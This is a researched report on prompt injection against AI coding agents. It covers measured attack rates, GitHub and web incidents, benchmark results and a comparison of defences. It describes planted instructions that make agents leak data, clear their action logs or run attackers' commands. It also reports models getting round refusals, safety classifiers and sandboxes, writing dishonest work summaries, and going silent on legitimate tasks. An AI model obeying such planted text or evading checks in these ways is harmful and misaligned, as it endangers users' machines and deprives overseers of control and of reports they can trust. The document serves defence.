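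The attackers chose their targets. Nineteen attacks were in projects owned by Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, and 24 addressed a particular agent that the project ran. Nine named that agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers must have studied its setup.

The count of 43 probably overstates the number of attackers. One account filed 11 of the attacks on a single day, in its own repositories, as bait for other people's agents. Six attacks sent data to services that security researchers often use for testing. But the count leaves out visible text, commit messages, code and instruction files, so the total number of planted instructions on GitHub is unknown.

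On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact, some in issues that maintainers had closed. Closing an issue doesn't remove its text, so an agent that searches old issues can still read it.

Hidden text of all kinds rose from 7.0 to 15.4 findings per million new issues and pull requests between June and September. Coordination notes caused most of the growth, and attacks showed no clear trend. Attackers could forge these notes, because anyone who can comment can write one that looks the same. In ten projects, 47 notes recorded an approval or a skipped check. Nakibly and Babo saw no attacker copying a real note, but they did not test whether agents check who wrote one.

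README files, which a project's own maintainers write, rarely contained attacks. Among the two million most-starred repositories, 107 had hidden text for agents in the README, and four of those had an attack. The four attacks used two texts, each found in two copies of a repository. One was an instruction for visitors' agents to buy a certain token, and the other was an instruction to run a long installation and training job without asking the user. Another 250,000 READMEs from new repositories contained no attacks.

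### How common it is on the web

Khodayari and Acharya (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from October 2025 for 3,963 phrases typical of planted instructions. After reviewing the matches, they confirmed 12,075 planted instructions, about 1.0 per 100,000 addresses. They found another 3,312 by searching only for such text in search services for internet-connected servers. Nakibly and Babo give a rate of 1.3 per 100,000, which is slightly too high because they divide the combined total of about 15,300 by the 1.2 billion addresses, although the extra cases came from outside that sample.

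The two studies used different methods, so their rates can't show whether GitHub or the web has more planted text. A phrase search also misses planted text that is worded unusually or written in other languages.

The web cases had different aims from those on GitHub, and one case could have several:

| Aim | Cases among all 15,387 |
|---|---|
| Disrupt the AI system, for example by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
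| Protect personal information or copyrighted text from reuse | 4,093 |
| Make AI systems reveal themselves | 3,096 |
| Promote a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Steal data | 13 |

When a coding agent is choosing an email service, the promotional cases matter most because they could change its choice without causing a visible failure. The disruptive cases include 157 with instructions to run a harmful command, such as one that deletes files or a database.

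The 12,075 instructions were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000. An agent that opened 100 random pages a day would find one of these pages about every three and a half years. But agents don't open pages at random, and an attacker can put text on a page that answers a common programming question. The numbers may also have grown, since Khodayari and Acharya cite a Google report of a 32% increase in malicious cases between November 2025 and February 2026.

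### Why a model can't reliably tell an order from information

As David C explained in comparing models with databases, a model receives instructions and information in one stream of text. Labeling which is which makes the model less likely to confuse them but doesn't rule it out.

The wording of an instruction often doesn't show whether it is an attack, either. "Skip this check" is ordinary configuration from a maintainer but an attack from a stranger. Nakibly and Babo therefore defined an attack by its victim instead of its wording. Their classifiers did badly at this. Of the 1,019 items that the stronger model labelled as attacks, only 32 were, and it mislabelled the other 11 real attacks. The human reviewers could look up the author, the repository and the code, while an agent that sorts issues may have little more than the issue itself.

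In one case, the attacker had some right to give instructions. The owner of a small game bot had a coding agent build features that players requested. One player asked for a new command that would also secretly award that player a million points. The agent was supposed to treat the request as a specification, so it had to accept the new command and reject the secret award.

An agent that believes a false statement, such as the wrong unit for a timeout, is still doing the developer's task, and a test or a second source can expose the mistake. If it follows a planted order, it is doing someone else's task, and checking facts won't reveal this because the problem is that the order's author had no authority to give it. An outdated instruction file can also make an agent follow the wrong order, but its author did have that authority.

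A model can resist planted orders but not planted falsehoods. *When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026) tested attacks on models that produce compliance documents. Attempts to override GPT-4o's instructions worked in 30% of trials, while attempts at falsification worked in 100%. GPT-4o is an older model and wasn't coding in these tests, but the results suggest that training a model to refuse planted orders may not stop it from repeating planted falsehoods.

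Noticing an attack doesn't guarantee that a model will resist it either. In an experiment on web pages, Khodayari and Acharya saw six cases in which a model pointed out the planted instruction and followed it anyway.

### What an attack success rate measures

The attack success rate is the share of attempts in which the attacker achieves their goal. It depends on the model, harness, permissions, task and attack, so two studies of the same agent can report very different rates.

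It also matters how often an attacker can try. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is:

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not fully independent, since an agent that rejects a text once will probably reject it again. But an attacker can change the text, or leave it where thousands of different agents will read it.

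In *Your AI, My Shell*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested two AI coding editors, Cursor and GitHub Copilot. They added 314 different malicious instructions to rule files, which work much like AGENTS.md, and asked the editors to refactor a project according to the rules. The editors ran the attacker's commands in 41% to 84% of attempts, depending on the editor, the model and the project.

The attacks were more likely to succeed because the planted text was in a file that the editor is meant to obey and because the researchers had turned off all requests for approval. Success also depended heavily on the attacker's framing. In a smaller test with 20 attacks, different ways of presenting the same demands led to anywhere from 0 to 19 successes. The models tested are now more than a year old, so the 84% is not an estimate for current agents.

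### Tests on newer agents

*IterInject* (2026) measured how an attacker's effort affects the success of planted instructions against Claude Code. It set nine goals, from leaking information to changing files permanently. A plain order and a single disguised version each achieved one goal. An automatic system that repeatedly revised the text based on the agent's responses achieved five: all three information leaks and two of the three temporary actions, such as running a command. It fully achieved none of the three permanent changes.

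The harness makes a difference too. In *CARI* (2026), attacks on GPT-5.4-mini worked 84.7% of the time in a minimal research harness and 61.3% of the time in Codex. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate fell from 98.0% in the minimal harness to 58.7% in Claude Code. These averages hide large differences between the attacker's goals:

| What the attacker wanted | Success in Codex and Claude Code |
|---|---|
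| Collect the machine's IP address | 100% |
| Clear the record of the agent's actions | 100% |
| Install an untrusted package | 93.3% to 100% |
| Collect information about user accounts | 13.3% in Codex, 0% in Claude Code |
| Change file permissions | 0% |
| Add a key that lets the attacker log in | 0% |

Installing a package is a normal part of programming, which may be why the agents so rarely objected. The failed attacks contained openly security-sensitive commands or file paths, so the agents may have reacted to the wording instead of the attack's goal. These results can't show which one they reacted to.

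Attacks that people actually posted were less successful. Nakibly and Babo replayed their 43 GitHub attacks on five models, each acting as the kind of agent that the attacker had targeted. The tools were fake and only recorded what the model tried to do. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6-Terra never followed a planted instruction. GPT-5.6-Luna, a smaller and faster model, did so in eight of the 43 attacks (19%). Seven of those eight targeted agents that sort new issues. Projects are likely to choose a small, fast model for that job because the agent runs on every new issue.

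Models that resisted the planted instructions sometimes failed to do the legitimate work too. Claude Opus 5.5 returned no answer in 22 of the 43 runs. After the researchers removed the hidden text, it still returned no answer in six runs.

Instructions planted in web pages were even less effective. Khodayari and Acharya asked 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different planted instructions. The models followed the instructions in 3.9% of runs when given the page as plain text and in 1.1% when given the HTML. Plain text removes the signs that an instruction was hidden from human readers. The HTML figure is partly misleading, though, because some models produced no usable answer when a long page exceeded their limits.

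The drop from 84% in 2025 to 19% or zero in the GitHub replay doesn't measure progress, because the tests differed. Liu and colleagues put their instructions in a trusted file and gave the editors full permissions, while Nakibly and Babo replayed strangers' instructions from public issues and judged only the model's first response. Newer models probably resist better, but showing this would require testing both generations with the same attacks, permissions and tasks.

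The harm a planted instruction can do also depends on the agent's permissions. If an agent that labels issues has no shell and no secret token, a planted instruction to send the token somewhere does no harm, even if the model tries to follow it.

### How the developer's request changes the risk

In *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) kept the attack the same and varied the developer's request. They planted malicious code in 20 real repositories and ran Codex with GPT-5.4 on them 1,920 times. The attack succeeded if a secret stored on the machine reached the researchers' server. Codex could run any command without approval.

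Unlike the attacks above, this one only requires the agent to run the project's own files, not to obey any text. A developer who ran the same tests by hand would also trigger the code.

| Task | Attack success rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Run the tests | 45.5% | 41.1% to 50.0% |
| Install and build the project | 24.9% | 21.2% to 28.9% |
| Add a feature | 14.8% | 11.9% to 18.2% |
| Fix a bug | 8.6% | 6.4% to 11.5% |

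Attacks succeeded 5.3 times as often when the agent ran the tests as when it fixed a bug (Zhu and colleagues give the ratio as 4.5, which doesn't match the success rates they report). The malicious code was in a test file for both tasks, so its location doesn't explain the difference. An agent fixing a bug may run only a few tests, while a request to run the tests leads it directly to the file with the malicious code.

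For installation, the code was in a configuration file instead, so that comparison mixes the effects of the task and the code's location. Still, when Codex had read the poisoned file, it warned the user in 35.7% of the installation runs but only 11.3% of the test runs. In one installation run on Axios, a popular JavaScript library, it noticed a suspicious setup script and warned the user before running it. In a test run on the same project, it treated the poisoned file as ordinary test code, ran it and kept working on the failing tests.

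The phrasing of the request mattered much less. The researchers collected real prompts from social media, grouped them into 15 styles and chose the three that differed most from a standard request in an early trial. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by 29%, with an interval from 2% to 49%. Requests full of typos seemed to raise the rate slightly, but that could be chance. Choosing the most extreme styles from a trial tends to exaggerate such effects.

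Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for the effect of short requests. They suggest in one place that the agent explores more and discovers the poisoned files, and in another that it does less work and never reaches them. Their data support the second explanation. Agents given short requests read the poisoned file about as often as other agents and gave no more warnings. In one matched pair of runs, the agent made 37 tool calls and ran two test commands after the short request, compared with 52 tool calls and six test commands after the standard one. Vague requests are therefore not a useful safety measure, because the agent may also skip work that the developer wanted.

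Adding security rules to the agent's instructions led to more warnings but did not clearly reduce successful attacks, often because the warning came after the code had run. The other combinations of agent and model in the study were also most vulnerable when running tests, although Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest rates of successful attacks overall.

Liu and colleagues had found that the user's request made little difference to whether an attack worked, with at least 15 of 20 attacks succeeding for each of five requests. The two results are compatible because the editors in the 2025 test found and followed the rule file whatever the task was, while a poisoned test file has no effect until the agent runs it.

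### Two incidents and a demonstration

One attack led to a tampered release of Cline, a coding agent. Its maintainers used an AI agent to sort new issues. As Willison explains, a planted instruction in an issue could make that agent corrupt stored files that the project's release system later loaded, which would expose the keys for publishing on npm. A researcher had reported the flaw, but Cline didn't respond in time, and an anonymous attacker published version 2.3.0 of the package. The only change was that it also installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. The maintainers have since withdrawn that version, but it affected anyone who installed it, whether or not their own agent had read a planted instruction.

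The second incident happened on a real machine. In October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that a customer's coding agent had tried to install `function-color`, a known malicious npm package. The agent was following instructions in an AGENTS.md file in the Downloads folder, where it had started its session. Forever Security's product blocked the installation before any code ran.

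Nobody knows how the file got there. Forever Security showed that a web page can save an AGENTS.md file to the Downloads folder without a click, and reproduced the attack on Codex and Claude Code. According to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026), Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of the company's tests. The company also reports that about half of its customers run agents in that folder. In *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, Cornelißen (2026) points out that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that nobody has independently checked its figures.

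eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes the third case, a demonstration by Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN. Its researchers built a repository that contained no malicious code. When Claude Code worked on the project, it met an error, followed the suggested fix and ran a script that fetched a command from elsewhere. That command gave the researchers remote control of the machine. SecurityWeek quotes a passage in which the researchers list "an error message it trusted" as the first of three steps between the agent and the attack.

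A scan of the repository would have found nothing, because the harmful part arrived only when the script ran. The agent also had good reason to trust the message, since it solves most ordinary problems by reading an error and trying the suggested fix.

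## Checks between reading and acting

A bad line of text can be caught at several points, from the publisher's own testing to whatever checks the agent makes after it has acted on the text.

### At the source

The vendor in the email example can run every command in its documentation before publishing a page. Python's `doctest` tool runs the examples in a library's documentation and compares the results with the ones shown there. A publisher can similarly test install commands on a clean machine after each release, so that it can find and correct outdated ones.

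A vendor can find an unowned name by running the commands on its pages, but only until a stranger registers that name. After that, the test passes and may run the stranger's code on the vendor's machine. The test therefore has to check that the package's owner matches the vendor's own account before installing anything. It also has to run on a schedule, because a domain can expire even if nobody edits the page. This is little work, because the faulty files in Hertz's research contained only about two such commands each. The vendor can also register any unclaimed name that its pages mention.

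Maintainers can scan instruction files for outdated names, as Treude and Baltes did, though this produces some false alarms. A publisher's tests don't help if the publisher is the attacker, as with the fake Postmark package.

### At retrieval

A list of trusted sites keeps out most pages by strangers, but it doesn't check who wrote the pages on the sites it approves. Nakibly and Babo found all 43 of their attacks on GitHub, which few developers could leave off such a list. The list also lets through a vendor's own mistakes, and it may exclude the forum thread that corrects them. Hiding source names from the model would weaken its bias towards famous sites, but would also remove a clue to who wrote the text.

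A stored copy of a page protects the agent from text an attacker adds later, but not from malicious text already in it. It can also lead the agent to use an outdated command after the vendor has corrected the page.

An agent can avoid outdated commands by reading the library's version from the project's files and opening the documentation for that version, or by asking the installed program for its help text. The best evidence for version-matched documentation comes from an experiment by Ashik and colleagues, in which full documentation almost doubled the share of programs that both used an update and ran. The researchers supplied the right page, so an agent that has to find it will probably gain less. The page for an old version may not mention a security flaw discovered later, so an agent should also check the newest release notes.

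### Training models to resist planted instructions

The makers of the leading models train them to ignore instructions that arrive inside data. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes an automated attacker the company built for this purpose. OpenAI trains its models against the attacks while trying to preserve their ability to finish the legitimate task.

The makers publish the results in system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the figures for Astra and the Gray Swan figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol's result on OpenAI's own test comes from TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. The Decoder, Digital Applied (2026) and VentureBeat report figures for Claude from Anthropic's system cards.

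| Model | Test | How the test counts success | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 3.77% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own indirect attacks | Average per attempt | 0.21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | At least once in 15 attempts | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks, safeguards on | At least once in 15 attempts | 8.5% |
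| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan | Within 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | Any success | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 200 attempts per scenario | 0.41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Coding in a restricted setting, no safeguards | 200 attempts | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | One attempt | 17.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no safeguards | At least once in 200 attempts | 78.6% |

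Anthropic has since released newer Claude models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model to date on an external prompt injection benchmark. The *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every injection test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, reviews a November system card that also covers prompt injection, so the figures above do not describe Anthropic's newest model.

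For Google's Gemini, the available evidence comes from an outside company, PromptArmor, and doesn't include a comparable attack success rate. The company's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long business tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with successful attacks on Gemini 4 Carbon. If that is right, the model is not immune, but the result provides little evidence of how often attacks on a coding agent would work.

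### Why the figures can't rank the models

Opus 4.6's vulnerability to attacks depended heavily on the setting. It resisted every attack in a restricted coding environment, but almost one attempt in five succeeded when it operated a graphical interface. Safeguards lowered the attack success rate after 200 attempts in that interface from 78.6% to 57.1%.

A rate per attempt also can't be converted into a rate over many attempts. If attempts were independent, Sol's 3.77% would become 1 − (1 − 0.0377)^15, or about 44%, over 15 attempts, and Astra's 0.21% would become about 3%. Gray Swan measured 27.0% for Sol and 8.5% for Astra. The calculated and measured rates differ because the two tests use different attacks and repeated attempts are not independent.

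OpenAI's own test may also overstate Astra's resistance to attacks, because the company trained the model against GPT-Red and used GPT-Red's attacks to evaluate it. Astra's failure rate was about 18 times lower than Sol's on that test, but only about three times lower on Gray Swan's. Part of this gap comes from counting failures differently, since a rate over 15 attempts falls more slowly than a rate per attempt.

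Even the ranking of models can change from one test to another. On OpenAI's indirect attacks, GPT-5.6-Luna had the lowest failure rate of its family, at 2.94%, compared with 3.32% for GPT-5.6-Terra. But when Nakibly and Babo replayed real attacks from GitHub, Luna followed some of them and Terra followed none. The replay was a small test, but a developer choosing a model to sort new issues would learn more from it because it is closer to that job.

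Ranking Opus 5 against Astra on their Gray Swan results would require the same attacks and safeguards for both models. Astra's figure covers a particular set of attacks from early 2026, with safeguards on. These two results still look the most comparable, since they come from one company and allow the same number of attempts. Small gaps between scores mean little. For example, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, scored 2.6% and 2.8%.

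Gray Swan is independent of the model makers but works with some of them. Its staff wrote a paper about a public competition in attacking agents with staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and two government institutes (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). Working together gives the makers early access to good attacks, which helps them fix weaknesses but can also make later tests on similar attacks easier to pass.

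### What resistance leaves out

Low rates are not a guarantee. OpenAI wrote in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely ever to be fully 'solved'", as Fortune (2025) reported. Resistance can also leave useful work undone, as when Claude Opus 5.5 often returned no answer in the GitHub replay.

This training targets text that tries to redirect the agent, which an honest mistake does not do. Suppose the vendor's page contains `npm install vendor-mail`, but a stranger now owns that package name. An agent that runs the command is doing what the developer wanted and following the right company's instructions, so even a model with a perfect score on every injection test could install the stranger's package.

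A separate filter that scans incoming text for hostile instructions would also miss that line, because the line is identical to a safe one. A filter strict enough to flag install commands would flag nearly every installation guide. Even without such a rule, most of the alarms from Nakibly and Babo's classifiers were false.

### Security rules in the prompt

Developers who can't retrain a model can add rules to its standing instructions. *SKILLSHIELD* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to write such rules automatically. A model reads examples of known attacks, extracts warning signs such as a command that deletes files or a path to stored passwords, and condenses them into a document of at most 10,000 characters. The harness puts the whole document in the prompt before the session starts. The document takes up about 2,400 tokens of context, and the method doesn't require a second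 model to check each action.

The researchers wrote the rules using half of RedCode, a set of harmful requests, and tested them on six models using the other half. The table shows the average share of harmful tasks that succeeded.

| Defence | Harmful tasks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 67.4% |
| Llama Guard 3, a separate model that screens requests | 42.7% |
| One set of rules for all kinds of attack | 43.6% |
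| Rules written for the one kind of attack in the test | 14.5% |

The general rules stopped about a third of the harmful tasks that would otherwise have succeeded, but more than four in ten harmful tasks still succeeded. The specific rules did much better, but a developer would have to know in advance which kind of attack to expect, and an ordinary coding agent could face any kind.

The models refused about as many tasks with Prompt Guard 2, another filter in the study, as they did without a defence (11.1% compared with 11.5%). The filter is built to spot attempts to manipulate a model, and it may have missed the harmful requests because most of them were direct.

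The rules rarely made the models refuse ordinary programming tasks. Across 731 of them, the models refused for safety reasons in 0.14% of cases on average. But Wu and colleagues did not measure whether the models could still complete such tasks, and one result suggests they should have. With rules derived from its own earlier failures, GPT-oss-120B refused only 0.1% of the harmful tasks, yet failed at 92.5% of its attempts to carry them out. The rules may have made it worse at using its tools, which would also hurt its performance on ordinary tasks.

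The study also does not show whether the rules help against planted instructions. RedCode tests harmful requests but does not separate those that come from the user from those that come from a file. A model's ability to resist planted instructions can differ from its ability to refuse harmful requests from users. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, did well on Anthropic's injection tests but refused malicious requests less often than any other model Anthropic tested alongside it.

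### Checks before an installation

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a 2026 paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, argues that developers should treat the model as an untrusted part of the system and have the other parts enforce the rules that matter. When an agent installs a package, this means the harness checks the package regardless of the model's assessment of it.

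A registry lookup shows a package's publisher and age, which can expose a claimed name. It doesn't show whether the package is good, and even a popular package can be wrong for the job.

Under a waiting period, the harness refuses any package or version published less than, say, a week ago. Even a one-day wait would have stopped the first installations in Hertz's test. The wait only helps if someone else examines the package in the meantime. Automatic scanners do much of this, so the method can still work if every developer waits. The main drawback is that security fixes arrive late too, so developers need a way to let an urgent fix through.

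A pinned version stops a package from changing after the developer has accepted it. A developer who had pinned an early version of the fake Postmark package would not have received the line of code that copied users' emails. The pin should also cover the package's dependencies, because the PromptMink attackers put their malware there. Pinning gives no protection at the first installation, when the agent may pin the malicious version. It also keeps old flaws in place until someone updates the package.

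### Approval by a person or a second model

Human approval can stop any kind of bad action, if the person notices it. But reviewing 300 commands in a session, at ten seconds each, takes 50 minutes. A developer who sees only `npm install vendor-mail` also has little information to judge it by. The request would be more useful if it included the package's publisher, its age and the page where the agent found its name.

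An agent can save the user's attention by asking only about important actions. OpenAI tested this in workplace apps for email, sales and similar jobs, not in coding. It gave the model a written policy on when to pause for the user's approval. The tasks were deliberately full of traps, but each had a safe solution.

| Share of tasks with a harmful or unauthorised result | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
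|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy more than halved Sol's rate, mostly by preventing unauthorised transactions, which fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. It did little for Astra, whose rate was already low: Astra's rate of leaking data was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it. Such a policy depends on the model recognising that an action needs approval, and an agent that trusts a vendor's page may see nothing unusual in an installation.

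A second model can also review commands, as in Codex's Auto-review, but this works only if the agent accepts its decisions. In a test that began just after a refusal, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get round the refusal in 5% of runs, mostly by sending a similar command again, while GPT-6 Astra never did. When the obstacle was an ordinary warning, such as an access error, Astra looked for a way past it in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. Anthropic's monitoring also caught rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, according to the model's card.

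The reviewer can make mistakes too. Willison (2026) describes a case in which Claude Code's auto mode allowed a command that started malware. When Claude detected the problem and tried to stop the malware, auto mode blocked that command.

### Sandboxes and limited credentials

Willison concludes from this case that developers should run unattended agents in a sandbox, restrict their network access, and keep personal folders and access keys out of their reach. These limits apply even when the model, the filter and the reviewer are all wrong. If the shop's agent works on a copy of the database with a key to a test email account, a malicious package can steal only the test key and some sample orders, which does little harm.

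The sandbox has to let some traffic through, because an agent with no network access can't install packages or read current documentation. If the developer allows access to npm, bad packages can get in along with good ones. A bad package that can also contact other servers can send out whatever it finds. Sandboxes also have flaws. An outside tester saw Mythos 5.1 use a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its limits, an incident that Anthropic rates as low in severity.

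A sandbox doesn't help the agent choose better packages. An agent that would pick the package `vendor-mail` without a sandbox will also pick it inside one. If the package behaves well during the session, the developer may accept the finished code and put it on the live server, where the package runs outside the sandbox with the real key and the real customers' addresses. The choice of package therefore needs its own check before the code leaves the sandbox.

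### After the action

Testing is the last chance to catch a mistake before a person relies on the result, but it only works if some tests run. In the pyflow example, a command ran no tests, and `tail` hid its error. Two checks that take almost no effort can catch this. A shell setting called `pipefail` would have preserved the error, and a harness can also read the number of completed tests from the output and not count zero as success.

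For a bug fix, a stronger check is to confirm that a test fails on the old code and passes on the new code. This shows that the test exercises the bug, but not that the package is safe.

The agent should then report any source that misled it. Models have become more honest about such failures. When OpenAI gave models a task that needed a search tool but made the tool unavailable, GPT-5.6 Sol failed to mention the missing tool ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra. Digital Applied, citing Anthropic's card, reports that Claude Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries of its coding work in 4.6% of cases in one test, versus 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6.

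But an honest summary may still leave out a bad source that the agent worked around, as most did in the tests of stale instruction files. A direct request can change this. In one case, an added sentence made agents prefer existing code and report every conflict with the documentation.

A report helps others only if it reaches whoever can fix the page. An agent could open an issue with the vendor or propose a corrected line in AGENTS.md. Letting the agent change the line without review is riskier, because the correction could be wrong or come from a planted instruction, and every later session would load it. Hundreds of agents might also report the same typo, which would take up maintainers' limited time.

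### Four failures against each defence

The table applies the defences to four failures: a command that no longer works, a package name that a stranger has claimed, a listing with a false but persuasive description, and a hidden instruction to send away a secret file. The entries are inferred from how each defence works, not from testing them all.

| Defence | Outdated command | Claimed package name | False description | Planted instruction |
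|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher's tests | Catch it | Catch it if they check the owner | No effect if the publisher is dishonest | No effect |
| Trusted-site list | No effect | No effect if the name is on the vendor's site | Excludes unknown sellers | Excludes unknown sites, but not strangers' posts on trusted ones |
| Stored copy | Can preserve it | Can preserve it | Can preserve it | Excludes text newer than the copy |
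| Version-matched documentation | Corrects it | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| Training against injection | No effect | No effect | No effect | Usually works |
| Filter for hostile instructions | No effect | No effect | No effect | Catches some |
| Registry lookup | No effect | Reveals the wrong publisher | Reveals the publisher, but not the falsehood | No effect |
| Waiting period | No effect | Blocks it while it is new | Blocks it while it is new | No effect |
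| Pinned version | Can preserve the old library that it suits | No effect on a first installation | No effect on a first installation | No effect |
| Human approval | Works if the person notices | Works if the person checks the publisher | Works if the person knows the product | Works if the person sees the odd command |
| Sandbox and limited credentials | Limit damage | Limit damage | Limit damage | Limit damage |
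| Tests that must run | Reveal it | No effect if the package works | Reveal it if they cover the claim | No effect |
| Report by the agent | Helps later readers | Helps if the agent noticed | Helps if the agent noticed | Helps if the agent noticed |

The false description is the hardest of the four to catch automatically. It contains no instruction for a filter to find, its publisher is who it appears to be, and the package may install and run without an error. The agent can catch it only by testing the claim. To test a listing's claim that the package resends failed messages, for example, the agent can switch off the test mail server, send a message, switch the server back on and see whether the message arrives.
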